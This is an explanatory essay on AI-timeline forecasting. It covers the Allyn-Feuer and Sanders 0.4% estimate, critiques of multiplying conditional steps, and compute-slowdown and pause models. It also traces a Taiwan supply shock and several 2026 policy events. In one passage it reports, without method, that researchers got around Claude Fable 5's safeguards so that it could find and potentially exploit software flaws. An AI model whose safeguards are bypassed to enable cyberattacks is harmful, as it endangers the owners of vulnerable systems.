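Barnett allowed for regulation, war and depression by moving his overall forecast later. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) instead gave each kind of disruption its own probability and multiplied these into its forecast, which came to 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had placed well in several forecasting competitions. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on views about AI.

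The forecast bases its definition of transformative AGI on the contest rules. The AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost, set at $25 an hour. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify. Sanders said the probability would have been higher for AI that was merely as smart as people, or that doubled world output. The 0.4% is therefore not directly comparable with Cotra's or Barnett's figures, which concern AI's effect on the economy and do not require it to do every job.

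### Ten steps to 0.4%

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Kind | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | Technical | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | Technical | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | Technical | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | Technical | 60% | 2.3% |
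| Production of chips and power grows massively | Technical | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | Derailment | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | Derailment | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | Derailment | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | Derailment | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | Derailment | 95% | 0.40% |

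Sanders later explained how the two groups fit together. The technical steps give the probability of reaching transformative AGI by 2043 if nothing derails progress. The other five give the probability of avoiding derailment in a world that would otherwise succeed:

P(success by 2043) = P(on track) × P(no derailment, given on track) = 1.06% × 37.7% = 0.4%

A derailment here means a delay past 2043, so there is no further term for success despite one.

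Together, the five derailment factors imply a 62% chance that something stops a world otherwise on track. Removing that risk would raise the forecast only from 0.4% to about 1%, because derailment accounts for about 0.4 of the 2.4 orders of magnitude between certainty and 0.4%.

### The derailment figures

Sanders said he and Allyn-Feuer had considered only the most severe events and assumed many of those would not cause a long enough delay to matter.

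Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave **war** a 30% chance of derailing progress. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% in a world on track for transformative AGI, which implies that about three in four such wars would delay AGI past 2043. Their main example was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they expected to reduce the supply of AI chips for years. They also thought the approach of AGI would make war more likely.

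They also gave **regulation** a 30% chance, and here too they expected the risk to rise as AGI came closer. One critic did not necessarily dispute the figure but preferred to leave regulation out when discussing AI risk, because he wanted to describe what would happen if nobody intervened.

The forecast puts the chance that **a severe depression** derails progress at 5%. It assumes a 0.5% chance of a depression each year, or about 10% over 20 years, which implies that half of all depressions would cause a long enough delay. A critic thought one financial crisis in ten was more realistic. He saw no slowdown in scientific papers, patents or the size of AI models after past crises, and expected investors to keep funding a technology that was close to AGI. His figure would raise the chance of avoiding such a derailment from 95% to 99%, and the final forecast from 0.40% to 0.42%.

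Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave **a pandemic** a 10% chance. They thought a world approaching AGI would face less risk from natural pandemics and more from engineered ones than they estimated for the world in general.

**Delay caused by AI** has a 10% chance. A superintelligent but expensive AGI might warn people to slow down, to prevent a catastrophe that would harm both people and the AGI. A reader objected that this sounded like regulation, since people would have to act on the warning. If so, the forecast counts some of the same futures twice.

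Another reader raised a similar concern about war and depression, citing the path from the First World War through the Great Depression to the Second World War. Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seemed fairly independent, and that he and Allyn-Feuer had estimated each risk assuming the others did not occur. Even complete overlap would not change the conclusion much. If every derailment occurred in the same 30% of futures, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70% instead of 38%, and the forecast would rise to 0.7%.

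### Multiplying steps that depend on one another

Several readers objected that the steps are not independent. For example, better AI would attract more money for chip factories and help engineers design robots. Dependence does not make multiplication wrong, however, because the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

holds for any two events. The difficulty is in estimating the last term. A forecaster has to imagine a world where the earlier steps have succeeded, and may instead give a probability that suits the present world.

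A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is generally fast, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise, each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which case holds would give each step a 42% chance, and multiplying those five probabilities gives a 1.3% chance that all the steps succeed. The correct figure is 12%, because the steps tend to succeed together. To get it, the forecaster would have to raise the probability of the next step after each success, from 42% to 56%, 72%, 82% and finally 87%.

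Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, especially by overlooking other routes to the same outcome. One reader doubted that Yudkowsky's two examples were enough to discredit the method. Businesses often estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, which the reader thought worked better than guessing the overall rate.

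Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection, acknowledging that any chain of ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. They said they had raised some of theirs to account for earlier successes. They gave 46% for chips and power, for instance, much higher than they would have without assuming progress in AI. They also invited critics to supply their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. Reaching 10% would take a geometric mean of about 79% across the ten factors, and theirs is about 58%.

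Another objection concerns the steps themselves, so replacing the numbers does not answer it. A critic argued that algorithms, computation and robots can partly substitute for one another, since very good algorithms need fewer chips and very capable AI can work with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the correct answer is 1 in 2.

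Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional and that they had considered a wide range of possible computing needs before settling on a single figure. This accounts for some of the trade-offs between algorithms and chips, but it does not fully answer the criticism. A chain of required steps still counts a future as a failure when one step falls short, even if an unusually good result on another step could compensate. The compute-based models handle this better because they multiply *quantities*, such as spending and algorithmic efficiency, and compare only the product with a requirement.

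### Delay and the deadline

A critic asked whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a war over Taiwan would make AGI impossible. Sanders said they did not. Their figures measured the chance of a delay past 2043, and he expected most wars, pandemics and depressions to cause no such delay.

The same war can therefore count as a derailment or not, depending on when AGI would otherwise have arrived. A five-year delay would move AGI from 2033 to 2038, still before the 2043 deadline, but AGI due in 2041 would arrive in 2046 and count as derailed. Sanders considered the technical steps so difficult that success, if it came at all, would probably come near the end of the period. He said this was why he and Allyn-Feuer gave higher odds of derailment than their critics would. For example, he thought a delay of a few years from the loss of Taiwan's chip production might have an even chance of pushing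 AGI past 2043 if AGI was otherwise due in the last five or ten years of the period.

Their 41% probability of transformative AGI by 2100 confirms how much the deadline matters. The derailment factors for 2043 multiply to 38%, so using them for 2100 would cap the forecast at 38% even if every technical step were certain. Wars and pandemics have more time to occur by 2100, but AI developers also have more time to recover from them.

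Another critic found the timing inconsistent because, if the technical steps succeed only just before 2043, little time is left for anything to derail them. He acknowledged that a derailment could come earlier, in a world that would otherwise have completed the steps. But he thought this reading did not fit the paper, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders often assumed that AGI already existed, as in their discussion of engineered pandemics. Sanders replied that they did mean events before the steps were complete, and that AGI would probably exist well before it was cheap and capable enough to be transformative.

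Sanders did accept a related point about Taiwan. A world on track for transformative AGI would have greatly expanded chip production, so it might depend less on the island. He said their estimate for war might be too high because they had relied too much on where factories stood in 2023.

### No allowance for a race or mobilization

The forecast is multiplied by five derailment factors, and because none of them can exceed 100%, they can lower the forecast but never raise it. Yet a war could make transformative AGI more likely if it led a government to spend heavily on AI. One critic guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. That chance would be higher if the war began by 2030 and almost zero if it began in 2041.

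Another critic suggested adding "rerailments", extreme events that put a world on track when it would otherwise have missed the deadline. His examples were an international race like the space race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligent AI, and an economic boom that drove up investment. He gave each a 5% chance of being enough, for a combined chance of about 14%:

P(success by 2043) ≈ 99% × 14% + 1% × 38% ≈ 14%

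This is more than 30 times the original forecast. Even if each event had only a 1% chance, the result would be about 3%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events and agreed that this would give much higher numbers.

The effect is large because 99% of futures in the forecast are already off track after the technical steps. Removing every derailment would add less than 0.7 percentage points to the forecast, and a rerailment chance of just 0.7% would add about as much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated five risks of delay in detail, but in their framework a slightly larger chance of acceleration would matter more than all five combined.

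The 5% figures are illustrative, though, and probably too high if you accept the rest of the forecast. The critic acknowledged that most off-track worlds would miss the deadline by decades, while most on-track worlds would only just meet it. A delay of a few years is therefore enough for a derailment, but a rerailment would usually have to make up decades. A government crash programme could build chip factories, but it might not also solve robotics and reduce running costs. If the technical steps are easier than the forecast assumes, a rerailment is easier too, but it is needed less often.

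### The technical premises in late 2026

The lowest factor, 16% for running costs, depends heavily on an estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, 100,000 to a million times Cotra's central estimate. They based this partly on the size of the artificial network that researchers had needed to imitate a single neuron. They considered requirements for AGI from about 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP per second, without assuming that it would have to match the brain's computation.

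A critic tested the estimate against self-driving cars, whose computers performed about 10^14 FLOP per second. If driving uses at least 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that a car should need at least 10^18 FLOP per second. Sanders thought this was a good argument but was not fully persuaded, because the cars still struggled with crowded car parks, heavy snow and unfamiliar cities. He agreed he could accept a somewhat lower estimate. Lowering it by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% and raise the overall forecast to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

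Self-driving cars also influenced the 40% estimate for fast learning. Sanders pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with far less practice than a computer needs. An AI can play millions of games of Go against itself in simulation, but learning to teach children to swim may require slow, expensive experience in the real world. Critics replied that thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once and share what they learn.

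Sanders thought he disagreed most with one leading critic about how much AI would speed up its own development. He doubted that human-level AI at human cost would change much at first, because companies could already hire more researchers and chose not to. Cheap AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI found that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year from 2020 to 2025, which makes a 16% chance of low enough running costs look too pessimistic, at least for work done on a computer.

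Progress in software is less relevant to the 60% for robots. Sanders argued that many people would operate robots remotely for low wages, yet few companies hired them to, which suggested that the robots' bodies were not good enough. Better AI could help engineers improve those bodies, but factories would still have to produce the robots in large numbers. The forecast includes robots because of the strict definition. A reader who cared mainly about whether AI could threaten humanity removed the steps for robots and running costs, and the forecast rose to 4%. Removing chips and power as well raised it to 9%.

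How much the derailment factors matter also depends on the technical probabilities. If the first three steps were certain and the other two technical probabilities stayed the same, the chance of being on track would be 28%, and the original derailment factors would lower it to 10%. The reduction would be 17 percentage points instead of 0.7.

But a forecaster who assumes the technical steps are that much easier should also lower their estimate of derailment risk. AGI would probably arrive earlier, leaving less time for a war to begin and more time to recover from one before 2043. Spread evenly over 20 years, the original 62% risk is a little under 5% a year, so a shorter path would face less risk even without counting recovery time.

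A forecaster with different technical assumptions therefore cannot reuse the combined 38%. The estimates behind it are more useful, such as the 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and the 0.5% yearly chance of a depression. The forecaster could combine these with estimates of how long each event would delay AI, then check how often the delay pushed AI past the deadline. The original estimates assume a world on the way to AGI, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected more war and regulation, so a forecaster who disagreed with that expectation would have to adjust them first.

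## Studies that put a loss of compute through a forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assigned probabilities to wars, regulation and other disruptions, but used rough judgment to estimate how long each would delay AI. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead assume a slowdown, a pause or a supply shock and calculate its effects.

### Task horizons when compute growth slows

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used also grew exponentially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how slower growth in compute would affect the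 time horizon.

In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computation of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, usually within months.

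Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training and experiments take fixed shares of a developer's research compute. Since compute and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, the equations then reduce to one rule:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven.

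Losing compute therefore slows progress more here than in Cotra's model or Epoch AI's interactive model, which project algorithmic progress separately from spending. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, though their 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 37 times. Combined with their other estimates, the central figure implies that algorithms supply about half the growth in effective compute, so a model that left algorithmic progress on its old path would show about half the slowdown.

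The assumption about experiments leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues chose it because it was plausible and kept the equations simple, but they acknowledged that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without more chips. In an appendix, they added OpenAI's staff to the model, which had grown about 1.6-fold a year. With staff included, halving compute growth reduced the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

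That calculation counts only human staff. If AI systems tripled the effective research workforce each year, the same formula would give a reduction of a little under 40%. AI already does some of this research, so the simple rule may overstate the delay.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing AI models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because algorithms are nearly the same within each family. The model predicts that the time horizon will rise with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each AI model had used its training compute. They did not consider evidence from two families decisive, and the line flattened slightly for the largest AI models.

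The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, then extends it at the 2029–2030 growth rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
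| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after 2028. If growth halved in 2028, for example, a milestone due in 2029 would come one year late and one due in 2032 would come four years late. The delays are also longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the diminishing returns in their data, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

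The shock in this forecast comes from a company's spending plans and slows growth permanently. Whitfill and colleagues called the scenario mainly illustrative and gave it no probability. Events have not yet tested it, because the projected slowdown begins after November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

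Whitfill and colleagues also released a website where users can enter any path for compute and see the resulting time horizon. Unlike *GATE*'s settings, the path can change in a particular year, so a user could hold compute flat from 2028 to 2030 and then let it grow again. Users would have to enter a chip blockade in FLOP, because for paths in dollars the site assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

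The rule suits gradual changes better than sudden destruction. If a war destroyed half of a developer's chips overnight, the rule would shorten the time horizon as though the developer's algorithms had also become worse. But in the underlying equation for A, algorithms never get worse, and the developer could still use the AI systems it had already trained.

### "What if" and "how likely"

The four-year delay in reaching one-month tasks assumes that compute follows this path. Forecasting when those tasks will arrive also requires judging how likely the path is.

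Suppose a forecaster gave the slowdown a 30% chance and otherwise trusted the model completely. The forecast would then be a 70% chance that AI first completes one-month tasks in 2029 and a 30% chance that it does so in 2033. The average date would move to about 2030, but the median would stay at 2029. Reporting only 2033 would be as misleading as ignoring the slowdown.

The 30% probability has to come from evidence about budgets, investors or governments, because the equations give the same four-year delay however likely the slowdown is. It also has to be the probability of the event that causes the delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure for war would not work here, because it covers only wars that delay AI past 2043, while the four-year delay is based on one company's plans. To model a war, a forecaster would need the probability of the war itself and a separate projection of compute during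 and after it.

### A pause while compute keeps growing

Factories can keep making chips during a legal or voluntary pause in AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses this case in a model of how quickly a laboratory should develop AI when it is unsure how productive safety research will be.

In the model, the laboratory pauses at one level of capability for a chosen time and then resumes. If compute did not grow, a pause in which the laboratory learned nothing would only lengthen its exposure to the risks at that level. If compute grows during the pause, the laboratory resumes with more of it and passes later milestones faster, which can reduce its later exposure by more than the pause added.

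If compute grows at a continuous rate γ, and the pause starts at time z and lasts for a time δ, the research capacity that the laboratory gives up is

C = e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

This amount is fixed once the pause ends. A laboratory with ever more compute makes it up in less and less time, so the delay shrinks for later milestones. A milestone that was due at time T arrives at a later time T′, where

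e^(γT′) = e^(γT) + C

The table compares such a pause with two changes in compute itself. It uses the rule from Whitfill and colleagues for those two changes, and assumes that compute triples each year when nothing interferes.

| Disruption starting now | Delay if due in 1 year | Delay if due in 2 years | Delay if due in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves permanently | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
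| Compute stops growing for a year, then resumes its old rate | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Research stops for a year while compute keeps growing | 6 months | 2 months | Under 1 month |

The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on what happens to chip production. If investors expected the pause to last and cancelled their orders, the outcome would be closer to the second row than the third. A modeller who enters a one-year ban as a fixed one-year delay assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the ban also stops the growth of compute.

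The pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* can last any length of time, and the paper assigns it no probability because the laboratory chooses it. The paper relates the result to a warning from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, that compute left unused under an international agreement could make takeoff very fast once the agreement ended.

### The AI Futures Project's timelines model

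The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people. It first extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could become an "automated coder", a system able to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. It then projects "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and continues to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task.

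In this model, software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments, so AI researchers can speed it up even if compute grows slowly, but the need for experiments still limits them. In the median case, better research taste alone would not produce ever-faster progress, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take about 20% longer than the one before. Ever-faster progress usually also requires more compute or better coding. A loss of compute could therefore slow the later stages too, though by less in the 38% of simulations where taste alone is enough.

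Users of the group's website can replace the developers' estimates with their own, for example by choosing whether the time horizon grows exponentially, faster than exponentially or more slowly. They can also switch off some features. The developers project how much compute and how many staff a leading company will have each year. They saw a significant chance that growth would slow soon because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy.

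These projections can accommodate some disruptions, but the developers described the limits as ordinary. When they compared the model with its predecessor, the date for a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, was five years later. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of that delay. The comparison shows how a lasting reduction in growth affects the date, but it does not separate compute from staff or describe a shock.

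In the post that introduced the model, the developers mentioned no war, regulation or deliberate slowdown, either as an input or as a reason for adjusting the results. They did list several other omissions:

- Shortages of training data could slow progress.
- AI could automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy.
- Researchers with plenty of AI labour could turn to work that needs less compute.

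Two of the developers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, then gave overall forecasts that differed from the model's output. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He had similarly moved the earlier model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and thought the change had improved his forecast.

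Lifland also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The added 23 years could include a long war or ban, but the main reasons he gave for the change were not outside events, and it is unclear whether he allowed for any.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He also suspected that if AGI took longer to arrive, takeoff would be extremely fast, because so much compute would have accumulated by then. In the model, by contrast, early arrival and fast takeoff usually go together.

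The developers acknowledged that the further ahead they extrapolate, the more likely reality is to diverge dramatically from the model. A constant hazard rate would produce the same pattern, but they gave no rate, and they were writing about trends breaking for any reason.

In July 2026 the group proposed an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under the proposal, the United States and China would carry out a "verified slowdown", and companies would take perhaps a decade over development that might otherwise take one year. The 2040 date is a policy goal, not an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. The group thought the plan was worth recommending even though its audience would probably not listen.

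### Tracing a Taiwan shock through the economy

A war over Taiwan is the outside event that could most clearly cause a loss of compute. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the head of TSMC as saying that the bottleneck for AI is his company's supply of wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips. A long interruption to that supply could reduce the new chips available to nearly every AI developer at once.

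In October 2026, Daniel Carey of Epoch AI published a study of semiconductor supply shocks and "decoupling", the separation of economies that now trade with each other. He traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, he estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to these shocks as the United States.

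The tables show chips that a manufacturer buys inside other products. Suppose a carmaker buys $2 of chips and $20 of electronic parts for every $100 of cars, and chips make up a quarter of the value of those parts. The cars then depend on $7 of chips, more than three times what the carmaker buys directly.

Economists do this for all industries together. If M is the table of what each industry needs from the others per dollar of output, and d is what final customers buy, total production x satisfies

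x = Mx + d, so x = (I − M)^(−1) d

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up direct purchases, the suppliers' purchases, the purchases of those suppliers' own suppliers, and so on. With tables that cover several countries, economists can follow a chip from a factory in Taiwan through assembly in one country to a buyer in another.

The basic method assumes that industries use inputs in fixed proportions. It can overestimate the damage if companies find substitutes and underestimate it if a missing chip worth a few dollars stops production of an entire car.

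The results also depend on how finely the tables separate industries. Many group chips with computers and other electronics, but *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses newer OECD data that treat chips as a separate industry. Bloomberg Economics used OECD data for 2018 in an earlier analysis, which appeared in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*. Its economists traced lost chip supplies to the industries that use them and added the effects of trade barriers and financial turmoil.

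Both studies examine how a Taiwan crisis would affect economies. None of the timeline models covered here uses their results. *GATE* models a single world economy, so it cannot represent a difference between China and the United States, and Epoch AI's interactive model uses a fixed chip price. Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project published their models almost a year before Carey's study.

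The 2.7 is a ratio, so it does not give the size, length or probability of a shock. It also does not mean that China would lose 2.7 times as much AI compute, because cars, phones and machinery use chips too.

Even adding a forecast of total economic damage to a compute-based model would barely change the date it gives. Subtracting Bloomberg's $10 trillion damage estimate from world output in Epoch AI's interactive model would lower the ceiling on spending by only about 0.04 orders of magnitude. The loss of AI chips would matter far more, but economic output does not measure it.

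To calculate a delay, a forecaster would need to estimate how many AI chips the crisis would remove each year and how much of the remaining supply each developer could obtain. The leading companies might be able to protect themselves for a while by outbidding other users, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The forecaster could then enter these yearly estimates into the website that Whitfill and colleagues built, although it has difficulty with sudden losses.

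The size of the loss would also depend on when the crisis came. Under a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies committed $250 billion to semiconductor and AI-related industries in the United States, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. As new factories open there, a blockade of Taiwan should remove a smaller share of the world's AI chips.

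## Where the models draw the line and what a shock term would change

None of the four compute-based models assigns a probability to a war, a ban, a pandemic or a mobilization. Some of their inputs reflect the effects of such events, and *GATE* describes one of them as a setting users can switch on.

| Model | War | Ban | Pandemic | Mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Left out: supply follows one smooth path | Left out: Cotra excluded halts in words | Left out: the main data on algorithms end in 2019 | Absorbed: the Manhattan Project and Apollo help set the spending ceiling |
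| Full Takeoff Model | Left out: a user could reduce the stock of chips by hand | Left out: the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown | Left out: Covid-19 serves only as evidence that research can speed up | Absorbed: wartime munitions output helps set the growth of chip production |
| Direct approach | Left out: Barnett allowed for it separately | Left out: Barnett allowed for it separately | Absorbed, weakly: the spending trend runs from 2015 to 2022 | Absorbed, in part: the highest spending ceilings leave room for it |
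| *GATE* | Left out: a user can only raise the yearly loss of capital for good | Setting: a cap on training runs, though the list of inputs omits it | Left out: a user can only change population growth for good | Left out: the planner has no rivals and already makes every investment that pays |

No model treats any of these shocks explicitly by default. Users can add a cap in *GATE* to see what a ban would do, but this doesn't show how likely a ban is. The direct approach accounts for pandemics only weakly because Covid-19 did not stop AI research, so the trend contains no information about the effect of a pandemic that closed chip factories for years.

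Political reactions to AI remain outside all four models, including the two that generate some investment internally.

### Three events from 2026

One way to test whether an event could belong inside a model is to ask whether it would have happened if AI had stopped improving several years earlier. If it would not have, AI progress was one of its causes, and a fuller model might generate it.

The boom in data-centre spending would hardly have happened without AI progress. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would rise 77%, from about $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026.

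The spending boom looks like an early part of the surge that Davidson expected after "wake up". His model would generate the boom's timing, but he set its size himself. *GATE* would generate both the timing and the size. In the other two models, the boom is a preset trend. Cotra's trend came close to actual spending, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a forecaster can predict spending well without explaining it.

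Computation may have grown more slowly than the 77% rise in capital spending. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a buyer who wanted $100 billion worth of AI chips in a single year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was then about $10 billion, so most of the money would have had to go on chips poorly suited to AI. Capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment, and for higher chip prices when demand exceeds supply.

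The boom could end for reasons that have little to do with AI. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. A banking crisis could therefore cut their investment even while AI kept improving. Neither Davidson's model nor *GATE* would generate such a crisis.

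The June export controls had both technical and political causes. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

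Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only to government-approved organisations based in the US.

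A less capable AI would not have caused this alarm, so a fuller model could include a probability of government intervention that rises as AI improves. Even that model would have difficulty predicting this particular order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The government's relations with Anthropic were already poor, and Transformer could not tell whether officials wanted to improve safety or hurt the company.

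This event is therefore partly feedback and partly shock. AI progress can raise the *hazard rate* of government action, while politics and chance determine when officials act and against whom. A modeller could represent this by calculating the hazard rate inside the model and then drawing the event at random.

A commenter on *Timelines to Transformative AI*, an investigation of AI forecasts, made a similar point before GPT-5 came out. The commenter asked how the next jump in capabilities would affect investment and policy, and whether an early warning would bring more serious regulation. They expected such social and political factors to account for more of the uncertainty as transformative AI came closer. On this view, the same advance can raise both spending and the risk of a ban, so a modeller should not treat them as independent.

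The June order barely affects a compute-based forecast because it restricted the use of two finished models, not the computation available to train new ones. Even if all AI progress had stopped from 12 to 30 June, every later milestone would have been delayed by only 18 days.

The government's later actions could matter more. OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. A presidential order also set up a framework for officials to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only.

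A 30-day wait before every release makes each model a month late, but the delays do not add up, because developers can train the next model in the meantime. The wait would slow development more if developers also had to stop using the new model for their own research. The June order did this in part, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

**The November chip rule** depends on rivalry between states. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources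 who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips abroad.

AI progress gave the United States more reason to deny chips to China, but it did not create the rivalry. To generate the export rule, a model would need at least two states with separate chip supplies and some reason to fear each other, and none of the four models includes these.

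The rule also moves computing power instead of destroying it, so whether it counts as a setback depends on whose AI the forecast covers. If American developers rent the chips that Chinese companies give up, the first transformative AI anywhere could arrive on the same date or slightly earlier. A forecast of the first *Chinese* transformative AI would move later.

### The effect of a five-year disruption

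The growth rates in the biological anchors report are simple enough to show how an outside event would change a forecast date. The *Takeoff speeds report* restates them as continuous rates of about 28% a year each for spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Together they add up to 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, so growth of four orders of magnitude takes 11 years. After spending reaches its ceiling and grows only with the economy, the total rate falls to 59% and the same growth takes about 15 years.

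If an event ends before the crossing date, and growth then returns to its old rate from the new level,

change in date = length of event × change in growth rate ÷ normal growth rate

| Event lasting five years | Calculation | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stops growing | 5 × 28/84 | 1.7 years later |
| All three components stop growing | 5 × 84/84 | 5 years later |
| Spending grows twice as fast | 5 × 28/84 | 1.7 years earlier |

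Five years without growth in spending delay AI by less than two years because chips and algorithms keep improving. A ban that stopped only spending would therefore delay AI by far less time than the ban lasted. If it also stopped research and chip development, the delay would be as long as the ban.

These results assume that nothing later makes up for the event or limits its effect. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers.

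| Assumption | Five-year freeze in spending growth | Five years of doubled spending growth |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.7 years later | 1.7 years earlier |
| Spending returns to its old path over the next five years | No change | No change |
| Spending would normally reach a ceiling in year 8 | 5 months later | No change |
| Algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down with compute | 2.5 years later | 2.5 years earlier |
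| Algorithms become three times as efficient each year | 10 months later | 10 months earlier |
| Automation doubles total growth after two orders of magnitude | 1.7 years later | 1.5 years earlier |

A rebound erases the delay only if it finishes before the crossing date. After a financial panic, for example, investors might return and double the growth of spending for five years. Spending would be back on its old path by year 10, just before the crossing date. If the AI had been due in year 7 instead, it would arrive nine months late because spending would have only partly recovered.

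Mobilizations can reverse too, as wartime budgets usually do, and a complete reversal before year 11 would remove the whole gain. But a developer who finishes training during the surge keeps the trained model. If the compute requirement were only two orders of magnitude away, doubled spending growth would shorten the wait from 5.5 years to 4.1, and a later collapse in spending would not change that date.

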